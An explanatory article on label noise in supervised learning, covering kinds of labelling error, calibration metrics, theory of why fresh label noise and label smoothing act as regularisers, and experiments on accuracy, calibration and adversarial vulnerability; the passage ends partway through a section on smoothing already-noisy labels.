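# When label noise and imperfect data improve model robustness and calibration

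## Data errors, robustness and calibration

Label noise refers to training labels that differ from the correct ones. In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that each pair an input with a label, such as a photo with the word "cat" or "dog". Large datasets nearly always contain some wrong labels. Annotators make mistakes, photos are ambiguous, sensors fail, and the software that assigns labels has faults, as Diochnos explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026). Labelling by hand is also slow and costly, and cheaper substitutes, such as web scraping and hand-written labelling rules, also introduce wrong labels, according to *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025).

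Wrong labels usually make a model less accurate, so developers pay to avoid them. Recruiters offer attorneys $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). AI companies test the data they buy and blacklist vendors whose data is messy, the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人Pro reported in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). The EU's AI Act also has a rule on errors in the training data of high-risk systems.

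Yet some standard training methods amount to adding errors. Label smoothing, for example, trains a model on a target that puts a little probability on every class instead of all of it on one. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* that this is equivalent to injecting random errors into the labels, but that it tends to improve both a model's accuracy and how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. Whether this is a real conflict depends on the kind of error and on what "improve" means.

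### How a classifier learns from labels

Given a photo, a classifier outputs a probability for each class, perhaps 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". The class with the highest probability is its prediction, and that probability is its confidence. Training adjusts the model's parameters so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is

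L = −Σ y_c log p_c

where the sum runs over the classes, y_c is the probability that the target gives to class c, and p_c is the probability that the model gives to it. An ordinary label puts probability 1 on one class and 0 on the rest. The loss on a photo with the label "cat" is then simply −log p_cat: about 0.22 if the model gives "cat" 0.8, and 0.01 if it gives 0.99. The loss reaches zero only at a probability of 1. That is why, as Valdenegro-Toro explains in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), such labels push a model's confidence towards 1 whether or not its predictions deserve it.

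A wrong label has a large effect under this loss. Suppose the model correctly gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 but the label reads "dog". The loss is −log 0.01, or about 4.6, which is some 450 times the loss on the same photo with the right label, and training pushes the parameters strongly toward predicting "dog". A soft label instead gives the target as probabilities over the classes. If the target is 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", the loss is lowest when the model outputs exactly those probabilities, and greater confidence raises the loss.

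A large network can also lower its loss by memorising individual examples instead of learning what cats look like. This is called overfitting, and it makes the model do well on its training data but worse on new data. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues note in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) that deep networks tend to fit every training example in this way, including those with wrong labels. If noise helps at all, it may do so as a form of regularisation, which is anything in training that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely.

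### Kinds of data error

A photo of a cat may be labelled "dog" because a tired annotator clicked the wrong button, or because a researcher or an attacker changed the label on purpose. Diochnos reserves the word "poisoning" for attackers who choose which examples to corrupt, up to some limit; under noise, chance determines which examples can be corrupted. How the examples are chosen matters more than whether the errors are malicious. An attacker who may relabel only examples selected by chance does no more harm to a simple two-class learner than random flips at the same rate, because the attacker's only other option is to leave a label correct. An attacker who can choose the examples freely can do much more harm. In one case Diochnos constructs, relabelling slightly over 5% of the data is enough to force an error rate of at least 10%.

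Errors also differ in whether they form a pattern. Symmetric noise has no pattern, because it replaces labels at a fixed rate with ones drawn uniformly from all the classes. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) instead draws the replacement only from the other classes. With two classes and a rate of 20%, its convention makes 20% of labels wrong, while drawing from both classes makes 10% wrong, so noise rates from different papers are not always comparable. Systematic noise depends on the class, the input or the response. For example, annotators might mistake small dogs for cats, or make most of their errors on photos taken in the dark.

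Human errors are often systematic. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research and psychometrics to split an annotator's error into three parts:

error = β + ρ + σ

Here β is the difficulty of the item, which misleads even careful people; ρ is a stable tendency of the annotator, such as a lack of expertise or a leaning towards one answer; and σ is a momentary slip from fatigue or distraction. Only the slips look much like symmetric noise. Chew and colleagues found evidence of all three in a dataset where several people had judged whether one sentence follows from another.

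Systematic label errors can reduce accuracy more than random flips, which follow no rule, because a model can learn a rule such as "small dogs are cats" and apply it to new photos. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites earlier work in which class-dependent errors in 20% of labels reduced test accuracy by up to about 20%, even though robust models tolerate uniform noise.

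Finally, an error may be fixed or fresh. The annotator's mistake is fixed. It stays in the dataset and appears on every pass, so a large enough network can memorise it. Fresh noise is redrawn each time training uses the example. Under fresh symmetric noise at a rate of 20%, the cat photo is labelled "cat" on about nine passes in ten and "dog" on the other. Over many passes, these labels average to a soft label of 0.9 "cat" and 0.1 "dog", with no fixed wrong label for the network to memorise.

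Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating these cases as the same. The mistakes that developers pay to remove are mostly accidental, at least partly systematic and unchanged throughout training, whereas label smoothing corresponds to noise that is deliberate, symmetric and redrawn each time an example is used.

### Disagreement, noisy inputs and unwanted content

Careful annotators can disagree about a label without any of them being wrong. If an animal in a photo is so blurred that seven people in ten call it a cat and three call it a dog, a soft label of 0.7 and 0.3 records the ambiguity better than a majority vote. Text can be ambiguous too. In "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", an example from Chew and colleagues, the grammar leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk.

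*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) defines an annotation error as a label assigned for an invalid reason, such as a misclick or a misreading of the instructions. It distinguishes such errors from human label variation, which is legitimate disagreement due to ambiguity or differences in people's values. The paper cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

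Annotation errors are difficult to tell apart from genuine disagreement, because a lone dissenting label looks the same in both cases. For the dataset *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators explained their labels and then validated the explanations. A label counts as an error if its own annotator no longer stands by the explanation, while a minority label with a sound explanation is treated as valid.

Input noise is different from label noise. A grainy photo of a cat labeled "cat" has a noisy input but a correct label. Noisy inputs can lead to label errors, however, because people and programs misjudge degraded images. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses this effect to generate realistic label errors, for instance by adding speckles that gradually fill the gaps in a handwritten digit.

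Unwanted content, such as toxic text scraped from the web, may contain no errors, but people object to what a model might learn from it. The distinction between label noise and input noise is less clear for language models, which are pretrained to predict the next word of a text. Each word is the target for the words before it and part of the input for the words after it, so a corrupted word is both a wrong label and a noisy input.

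### What robustness means

Robustness is the ability to keep performing under some disturbance, and the term means little unless the disturbance is specified. In work on label noise, the disturbance is wrong training labels, and a method is robust if its accuracy on new, correctly labelled data falls little as labelling errors increase.

In other research, the disturbance is a shift in the inputs. A classifier trained on daylight photos, for example, may have to handle night ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested such a shift with a cancer-detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital system than the training images. In security research, the disturbance is an input that somebody has altered to cause an error, such as a cat photo with small pixel changes that make the model answer "dog". The model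 meets these adversarial examples after training, when the labels no longer play any part. A method can therefore be robust to one kind of disturbance but not another, so evidence about mislabelled training data does not establish how a model handles night photos or an attacker.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, because any single prediction is either right or wrong.

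The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) used as its main metric. To compute it, one sorts predictions into groups (bins) of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N the total. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 80 are correct, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are correct. The first group has a gap of 0.10 and the second has none:

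ECE = (100/200) × |0.80 − 0.90| + (100/200) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.05

The single number doesn't show that the whole problem lies among the most confident predictions, where overconfidence is most dangerous. It also depends on the number of bins, and Valdenegro-Toro notes that there is no best value for this.

Confidence scores can have a low ECE and still not be useful. The model above is right on 140 of its 200 predictions, or 70%. If its confidence were set to 70% on every photo, the ECE would drop to zero, but the confidence would no longer distinguish safe predictions from doubtful ones. This matters for selective classification, in which a model abstains on the inputs about which it is least confident. The original model, though worse calibrated, is right 80% of the time if it answers only the half of the photos on which it is most confident. Constant confidence gives no basis for choosing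 which photos to answer, so accuracy stays at about 70%.

Correcting the confidence scores afterwards does not help with this either. If every 90% is relabelled as 80%, the calibration becomes perfect, but the model still accepts the same 100 photos and gets 20 of them wrong. A perfect ranking would put all 140 correct predictions first, so the 100 accepted photos would contain no errors. Rabanser and Papernot prove that any recalibration that preserves the order of the confidence scores leaves selective accuracy unchanged. Temperature scaling, the most common correction, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, and can change the order slightly. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, it lowered the ECE but left the distance from a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained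 networks, which does change the order, reduced that distance the most.

The confidence scores of recent language models also don't always separate right answers from wrong ones. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found that the best-calibrated methods were not necessarily the best at identifying correct answers, and *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found datasets on which an AI's confidence was much the same for right and wrong answers. So even if noise improves a model's calibration, the model may not be any better at abstaining when its answer would be wrong.

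### Three claims to keep apart

Suppose a classifier trained on correct labels gets 95% of new photos right. If it gets 94% after being retrained with a tenth of the labels corrupted, it *tolerates* errors. If it gets 96%, the errors *helped*. If it gets 96% after being retrained with correct labels but softened targets, *a method that imitates errors* helped, which is no reason to leave real errors in a dataset. People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another.

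A mathematical proof can in principle establish any of the three, but only for the noise and learner it assumes. Diochnos's survey includes a classical result on tolerance. With two classes and enough examples, a learner that picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels will find an accurate one at any rate of random label flips below one half. The noise does not help the learner, which needs more data to overcome it.

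Experiments that inject noise are the most direct test of whether errors help, because the researchers also have the clean labels for comparison. Umar and colleagues randomly changed a share of the training labels once and kept the test labels clean. On 4,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, the noise lowered the test error of their smallest networks. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photos, it made no significant difference to the small networks. On both datasets, it raised the test error of networks just large enough to fit all their training data, and more noise raised it further. The MNIST result is evidence that noise can help, but only for fixed symmetric noise in very small models. Any such result also depends on the baseline, since noise that helps a model with no other regularisation may add nothing to one that already has some.

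Audits of real datasets reveal the errors that people and pipelines actually make, which injected noise lacks. An audit can show how many errors there are and whether they form a pattern, but measuring their effect on a model requires correcting the labels, retraining, and comparing the results on a clean test set. If the test labels contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, a model that has learned those errors will score higher for repeating them.

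Trials of label smoothing and similar methods test only whether imitating data errors helps. If a method is proven equivalent to some kind of noise, its results extend to that kind only. Studies of language models usually compare training runs with and without some corrupted data. This can test directly whether the corrupted data helps, provided that the runs otherwise match. A run with extra flawed text may do better just because it had more text.

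## Mathematical results on when noise helps and when it harms

Most of the theory of helpful noise averages over the noise to find the extra term it adds to the training loss. This term is often a penalty on how sensitive the model's output is, to its inputs when the noise is on the inputs, and to its parameters when fresh noise is added to the labels. This analysis doesn't apply to wrong labels that stay in the dataset, and several theorems show that fitting those labels exactly does harm.

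### Noise on the inputs

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what happens under squared-error loss when training adds a small random number to each input every time it uses an example and leaves the targets unchanged.

Take a model with one input x, one output y(x) and a target t, and let the noise ξ have mean zero and variance s². If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

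y(x + ξ) ≈ y + ξ y′ + ½ ξ² y″

where y′ is the slope of the output at x and y″ is its curvature. Now put this into the squared error (y(x + ξ) − t)² and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξ average to zero, and ξ² averages to s². Leaving out anything much smaller than s², the result is

(y − t)² + s² (y′)² + s² (y − t) y″

The first term is the ordinary error and the second is a penalty on steep slopes. The third is awkward because it can be negative, but it drops out at the minimum. Under squared error, the best model outputs the average target for each input, so the differences y − t average to zero at each x, apart from a correction of order s². That makes the third term of order s⁴, which is negligible. To this accuracy, training with input noise has the same solution as training without noise on

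(y − t)² + s² (y′)²

Statisticians call this Tikhonov regularisation. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a slope of 2 adds 0.04 to the loss and a slope of 10 adds 1. The model can still be steep, but only where that lowers the error by more than the penalty.

Bishop also derived a version for cross-entropy, in which y is a probability and the squared slope has a weight of 1/(y(1 − y)). The weight is 4 at a probability of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99, so the penalty for the same slope is about 25 times as large where the model is confident.

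The derivation assumes small noise, plenty of data, and a model flexible enough to output the average target. It concerns the average slope, so the model could still have a few steep places that an attacker could find. Because every target is correct, the derivation gives no reason to keep errors in a dataset. In another 1995 report, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, Bishop compares four ways of limiting a network's complexity, including training with noise, and prefers an explicit penalty for most practical applications.

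### Why fresh label noise resembles label smoothing

Label smoothing is linked to random label errors because the cross-entropy loss, −Σ y_c log p_c, is linear in the target y. If the label is random, the average loss over many draws is therefore the loss on the average label. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which proposed label smoothing, describes the smoothed target as the distribution of a label that starts as the true one and, with a small probability, is replaced by a random draw.

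With ten classes and a noise rate of 0.1, fresh symmetric noise keeps the true label 90% of the time and otherwise draws one of the ten classes at random. A tenth of those draws land on the true class, so the average target is 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers with this kind of noise in *DisturbLabel*.

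Matching these targets fixes how far apart the model's raw scores should be. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits z_c into probabilities with

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The ratio of two probabilities then depends only on the gap between their logits. For smoothed targets of 0.91 and 0.01, the best gap is ln 91, or about 4.5. Hard labels have no best gap, because widening the gap always lowers the loss. If the nine wrong classes have equal logits, the loss on a hard label is ln(1 + 9 exp(−gap)), which falls from 0.094 at a gap of 4.5 to 0.0004 at a gap of 10 but never reaches zero. Over the same range, the loss on the smoothed targets rises from 0.50 to 0.90.

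*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) studies linear classifiers trained with a loss that is lowest at a finite logit. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, training on hard labels makes the weights grow without limit, while smoothing and similar penalties gather the logits around a finite value. The paper proves that, for Gaussian data, the weights then point in the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical formula based on the means and covariances of the data. In this simple setting, the strength of the penalty strongly affects the length of the weight vector, which sets the classifier's confidence, but barely affects the vector's direction, which determines accuracy.

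Using a penalty rather than none can still affect accuracy. Beck and colleagues calculate that, in an idealised case where the informative feature has no noise of its own, the penalty reduces the number of examples the classifier needs from two per input dimension to one.

Smoothing and fresh noise are equivalent only on average. Suppose the model outputs 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is the model's probability minus the target. With smoothed targets, this is zero for every class, so the example no longer moves the parameters. With fresh noise, the derivative for the true class is −0.09 on 91% of passes and +0.91 on the rest. These values cancel out over time, but each one still moves the parameters. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) caution in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* that equal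 averages do not imply similar training, and Xie and colleagues measured different accuracies for the two methods.

### What label noise does to confidence

The same averaging shows what noise does to a model's stated confidence. Suppose there are two classes and each label flips with a probability of 20%. (This is symmetric noise at a rate of 40%.) Consider photos that look alike and of which 95% are really cats. The share with the label "cat" is

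0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77

and a model that learns this share will report 0.77 instead of 0.95. For any true probability, the rule is

learned probability = 0.2 + 0.6 × true probability

This holds for fresh and fixed noise alike, as long as the model learns averages and doesn't memorise individual labels.

A true probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and higher probabilities stay higher, so the model makes the same predictions and, if it is allowed to abstain, abstains on the same photos. Only its confidence changes. For photos on which it is right 95% of the time, its confidence is now 0.77, so it is underconfident by 0.18.

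Noise can improve calibration only by offsetting existing overconfidence, and the drop in confidence has to match it in size. Suppose that, without noise, a model reports 0.95 confidence on photos of which it gets only 77% right. If the flips lower its confidence to 0.77, by the rule above, it becomes perfectly calibrated on those photos. But if it was getting 90% of them right, the same drop widens the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.05 to 0.13, because the size of the drop doesn't depend on how overconfident the model was.

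Smoothing labels that are already noisy lowers confidence further. At a rate of 0.2, smoothing would reduce the 0.77 to 0.72. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) cites earlier work that found this over-smoothing under high label noise.

If the flip rate is known, one can undo the distortion. With a flip rate of 0.2, a noisy probability of 0.77 corresponds to a true probability of (0.77 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.95. Corrected losses for noisy preferences use the same idea. In reinforcement learning, a factor similar to the denominator here shrinks the reward signal when the grader makes mistakes.

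These properties depend on the noise being symmetric. Asymmetric noise can change a model's predictions as well as its confidence. Suppose annotators label 40% of cats as dogs but never mislabel a dog. A photo with a 70% chance of showing a cat will then be labeled "cat" only 42% of the time, so the model learns to answer "dog".

### Fresh label noise and flat solutions

Large networks usually have many parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly but behave differently on new data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, computes the loss on a small batch of examples and moves the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers it. Once the model fits every example exactly, the parameters stop moving unless new noise is added to the labels at each step.

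A model with two parameters shows where it moves to. Let the output be u × v × x, and train it on a single example with x = 1 and a target of 1. Any u and v whose product is 1 fit this example perfectly. With the loss ½(uv − target)², write r for the output minus the target and η for the step size. One training step gives

u_new = u − η r v

v_new = v − η r u

Squaring both and subtracting, the cross terms cancel:

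u_new² − v_new² = (1 − η² r²) (u² − v²)

So every step on which r is not zero brings u² and v² closer together, whether the target was too high or too low. Without label noise, r falls to zero and the process stops, perhaps at u = 2 and v = 0.5. If the target is instead 0.5 or 1.5 at random on each step, and the step size is 0.1, the difference between u² and v² shrinks by about 0.25% per step. After a thousand steps, less than a tenth of the difference is left, and u and v are both close to 1.

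The new solution is flatter, meaning the loss rises more slowly when the parameters change. Raising v by 0.1 changes the output by 0.2 at the old solution but by 0.1 at the new one.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a general version for squared error. It covers networks of any depth and width, provided that their outputs vary smoothly with the parameters. A setting that fits the data perfectly is stable under fresh label noise only if no nearby perfect fit has a lower value of

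(1/n) Σ ‖∇_θ f(x_i)‖²

This is the squared sensitivity of the output to the parameters θ, averaged over the n training examples. In the example above, it equals u² + v², which falls from 4.25 to 2. Blanc and colleagues also trained small networks to draw a curve through 12 points. Training with label noise produced curves that joined the points with few bends, while training without it produced curves that varied greatly with the random starting parameters.

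The theorem describes only what happens close to a perfect fit. *Shape Matters* (HaoChen et al., 2020) analyzes the whole course of training for one model, a regression whose weights are the squares of its parameters. It assumes that only a few of the many inputs matter and that there are far fewer examples than parameters. With enough label noise and the right schedule of step sizes, SGD provably finds the true rule, even from a very poor starting point. Gaussian noise added directly to the parameters does not achieve this, because it perturbs all of them equally. In this model, label noise moves each parameter in proportion to its current size, so a useless parameter that has shrunk to nearly zero stays near zero.

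HaoChen and colleagues saw a similar contrast on CIFAR-100, where training with large batches had made a network less accurate. Adding label noise improved accuracy by about 15%, enough to match small-batch training, while Gaussian noise improved it by about 2%. The label noise thus replaced randomness that the large batches had removed.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the theory to more general models. Starting near a perfect fit, SGD with fresh label noise comes close to a point where the following quantity is level:

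training loss + λR, with λ = ησ²/B

Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, B is the batch size, and R measures sharpness. For small steps, R is about a quarter of the loss's curvature summed over all parameter directions. Doubling the step size or halving the batch size doubles the strength of the penalty. Larger steps also increase the penalty on the sharpest directions more than on the rest.

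Damian and colleagues proved a matching result for two-class problems with randomly flipped labels, so squared error is not essential. They also tested whether label noise could improve networks that generalise poorly. On CIFAR-10, they started from two networks that fitted all the training data but scored only 76% and 48% on test photos. The second had memorised random labels before being trained on the true ones. After further training with labels freshly flipped with probability 0.2, the first network matched ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second came within 1% of it. The networks had no data augmentation or weight decay, two common forms of regularisation that might have reduced the benefit of the noise.

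None of these general theorems proves that a flatter solution is more accurate on new data. In the two-parameter example, the sharp and flat solutions make the same prediction for every x. Damian and colleagues relate R to a bound on test error, but they call the argument informal because it leaves out higher-order terms.

### When the signal is weak

Huang and colleagues prove a direct effect on test error for artificial data. Each input has two patches. One holds the signal, a fixed pattern whose sign gives the class, and the other holds random noise unrelated to the class. With n training examples, the signal's length is at most roughly 1/√n of the noise's typical length, so with 200 examples the noise is typically at least about 14 times as long as the signal.

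A network can fit such data by learning the signal or by memorising the noise patch of each example. Huang and colleagues analysed a two-layer network trained by gradient descent on the whole dataset at once, with and without fresh random label flips. The true labels are all correct. They proved that, with high probability:

- Ordinary gradient descent makes the training loss as small as one likes, but its test error is at least 24%.
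- Gradient descent with fresh flips never reaches a low training loss, but its test error is at most 2 exp(−Cd/n²), where d is the number of dimensions in a patch and C is a constant. This is close to zero when d is much larger than n².

In both cases the network at first learns the signal and memorises the noise together, but it memorises faster because the noise is much larger than the signal. In ordinary training, memorisation alone soon fits every label. Little error is then left to correct, so the learned signal stays too weak to matter. Random label flips keep undoing part of what the network has memorised about each example, so memorisation levels off. The network continues to learn the signal, because all the examples share it and most labels are correct at any given step, until the signal determines the predictions.

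The flip rate must fall within a range, because too many flips would obscure the signal. Noisy training also takes longer to reach a low test error than ordinary training takes to fit its data. However, it works with weaker signals than an earlier theorem required for sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that explicitly seeks flat solutions and needs two passes through the network per step.

Simulations with 200 training examples and 2,000 dimensions agreed with the theorems. Ordinary training drove the loss to almost zero but did poorly on test data. When training used 10% flips, the loss hovered around 0.5 while test accuracy climbed steadily. Because 2,000 is far below the square of the number of examples (40,000), the benefit may not need the very high dimensions that the proof assumes.

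Huang and colleagues also tested real photos. They added varying amounts of noise to the fine detail of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained a much deeper network, VGG-16, with 20% fresh label flips. At every noise level, it was more accurate than the same network trained without flips, and the gap widened as the images got noisier. Smaller tests on handwritten digits and on photos of planes and cars gave similar results. These results are strong evidence that fresh noise can help, but the conditions favoured it, with little data, weak signals and plain gradient descent as the comparison.

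### Fixed wrong labels and altered inputs

The results on flat solutions and weak signals hold only with fresh noise, because a large model can learn a fixed error. In the two-parameter example, suppose the target is always 1.5 by mistake. Once training brings the product uv to 1.5, r is zero and u² and v² stop moving closer together, so the model has learned the wrong answer without any benefit.

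Blanc and colleagues describe their fresh noise as equivalent to a dataset with two copies of every example, one with its target slightly too high and the other slightly too low. No model can fit both, so training never settles. They suggest that other hard-to-fit data might have a similar effect. If so, fixed errors could also help a model too small to memorise them, which would be consistent with Umar and colleagues' finding that fixed noise improved only their smallest networks.

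Networks large enough to fit fixed label errors can still do well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. Such a network gives wrong answers close to the mislabelled examples, but ordinary test inputs rarely fall there. However, an attacker can alter an input so that it falls close to a mislabelled example.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves that fitting randomly mislabelled data exactly can make a classifier vulnerable to small changes in its inputs. Imagine a cluster of very similar cat photos that makes up 1% of all photos. If the training set has 10,000 photos and 5% of the labels are flipped at random, about five photos in the cluster will be labelled "dog". The chance that none will be is about 0.7%. A classifier that fits every label will call those photos "dog", so a small change to any other photo in the cluster can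 produce the same mistake. If such clusters account for most of the data, any classifier that fits the labels exactly is vulnerable on most inputs, whatever its design.

Sanyal and colleagues' experiments on MNIST showed the same pattern. As they randomised more of the training labels, errors rose sharply on altered digits but much more slowly on normal ones. In a simpler two-digit task, over a range of noise levels, the test error stayed near zero while the error on altered inputs jumped. The network fitted the wrong labels late in training, and stopping before then left far fewer vulnerable inputs. Removing wrong labels is not a complete defence, though, as they also trace the weakness to the overly simple class boundaries that networks tend to learn.

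Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption that the data form clusters of a single class. Let N be the number of balls needed to cover all possible inputs, each with a radius of half the largest change that the attacker may make. If the number of training examples is at least

(8N / flip rate) × ln(2N/δ)

then, with probability 1 − δ, at least a quarter of inputs are vulnerable for any classifier that fits all the labels. The weakness of the theorem is the size of N, which can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For MNIST, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the guarantee would need more than 10^784 examples, yet the effect already appears with 50,000. They also prove that no much better bound is possible without further assumptions, because some classifiers can fit a great many wrong labels and stay robust.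 Real networks must therefore have some tendency of their own that makes matters worse. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports a related result, in which fitting noise makes the error on altered inputs explode even though the true function is robust.

None of these theorems applies to a model trained with fresh noise on otherwise correct labels, because it has no fixed errors to fit. Such a model may still be vulnerable to attack.

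An attacker's choice of which labels to corrupt affects a model's robustness to altered inputs less than it affects accuracy. Paleka and Sanyal prove that flipping labels at random makes a model nearly as vulnerable to such inputs as the worst possible choice of flips does, given somewhat more data and twice the allowed change to the input.

Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit human-annotated labels, of which about 9% were wrong on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100. On both datasets, these networks were harder for an attacker to fool than networks that had fitted the same share of random errors. On CIFAR-10, the network with human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. Human errors probably do less harm because people tend to mislabel unusual photos, which have few similar photos around them for an attacker to exploit.

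## Experiments that add noise on purpose

Label smoothing reproduces the average effect of fresh symmetric noise without randomly changing labels. Szegedy and colleagues introduced it in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* for a classifier trained on ImageNet, a benchmark of photos in 1,000 classes. Researchers have also added noise to model inputs and to the numbers that represent words inside models. In most of these experiments the original labels are correct, so the results show only whether artificial errors help.

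### Accuracy and calibration

Label smoothing first produced a small gain, lowering the error rate of Szegedy and colleagues' network from 23.1% to 22.8%. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) lists this result alongside a larger gain in speech recognition, where the word error rate fell from 8.9% to 7.0% or lower.

In their own experiments, accuracy hardly changed. They used a smoothing rate of 0.1, meaning that a tenth of the probability is spread evenly over all the classes. Accuracy went from 86.8% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100, and stayed at 80.9% on ImageNet. Calibration improved much more, as these ECE figures show:

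| Task | Ordinary labels | Ordinary labels, then temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

The networks trained on ordinary labels were overconfident, so lowering their confidence helped. But temperature scaling did slightly better on all three tasks, and it requires fitting only one number after training.

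Translation was the exception, because smoothing had a benefit there that temperature scaling could not match. A translation model builds several candidate sentences word by word and uses its probabilities to choose among them, so its confidence affects what it writes. Smoothing had earlier raised a translation model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 25.3 to 25.8. Müller and colleagues tried a range of temperatures on a model trained with ordinary labels and recovered only part of that improvement. The smoothed model had the higher BLEU score even though it gave the correct words a lower likelihood.

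### Tighter clusters and worse teachers

Smoothing also changes how a network represents photos internally. The last layer of a classifier compares a list of numbers computed from the photo with a template for each class, and the closer the match, the higher the logit. Because smoothed targets give all the wrong classes the same probability, the network learns to place each training photo close to its own class's template and equally far from all the others.

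Müller and colleagues showed this by projecting the photos of three classes onto a plane. Each class formed a broad cloud with ordinary labels, but smoothing shrank the clouds to tight clusters at the corners of a triangle. The ImageNet classes they plotted included two breeds of poodle and the tench, a fish. Without smoothing, a photo's position showed how much a particular poodle resembled a tench. Smoothing almost erased that information. The clusters were tight only for training photos, however, and spread out again for new ones, which is how the network could still produce different degrees of confidence.

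*Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) compared label noise with label smoothing on handwritten digits and found that both made the network's internal activity sparser, meaning that fewer neurons responded to a given digit. The effect was stronger with label noise. With smoothing, most neurons in the last hidden layer responded mainly to one digit, which may be why the clusters are tight.

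The lost information matters in knowledge distillation, where a student network learns from a teacher network's output probabilities. Those probabilities are useful because they show which classes an image resembles. Müller and colleagues first saw smoothing hurt distillation on handwritten digits. A teacher trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. Training the teacher with smoothing lowered its error rate to 0.59% but raised its student's to 0.91%. On CIFAR-10, smoothing again improved the teacher, but its students did no better, and sometimes worse, than students trained directly on smoothed labels.

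*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes that the effect is purely harmful, arguing that smoothing also moves the clusters of similar classes further apart, which makes the classes easier to distinguish. A teacher's output would then contain less detail about individual photos but separate similar classes more clearly, for example two kinds of poodle.

### Smoothing labels that are already wrong

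If smoothing resembles adding label noise, it should worsen the results of training on a dataset that is already noisy. Lukasik and colleagues tested this by comparing smoothing with loss correction, a family of methods designed for noisy labels. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) had proposed two versions of loss correction, which both require an estimate of how often each class is mistaken for each other class.

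Consider two classes whose labels flip with a probability of 20%. Backward correction replaces the label "cat" with a target of 1.33 for "cat" and −0.33 for "dog". These are not probabilities, but they average out correctly. A cat photo gets the label "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" otherwise, so its average target for "cat" is

0.8 × 1.33 + 0.2 × (−0.33) = 1

Forward correction leaves the label unchanged and adjusts the model's output for the expected label flips before computing the loss. An output of 0.95 for "cat" becomes 0.77, the share of such photos that would be labeled "cat" after the flips.

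Label smoothing moves the training target in the opposite direction from backward correction, for example to 0.9 and 0.1. Lukasik and colleagues show that both methods combine the losses on all the classes, but smoothing adds the losses on classes other than the given label, while backward correction subtracts them. In theory, then, smoothing looks as if it should make the effects of label noise worse.

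In practice it helped. The researchers replaced a share of the training labels with random ones and tested on clean labels:

- On CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels replaced, smoothing raised accuracy from 50.7% to 56.5%.
- With 60% replaced, it raised accuracy from 37.6% to 44.4%.
- On ImageNet with 20% replaced, it raised accuracy from 70.9% to 71.6%, while forward correction reached 73.4%.

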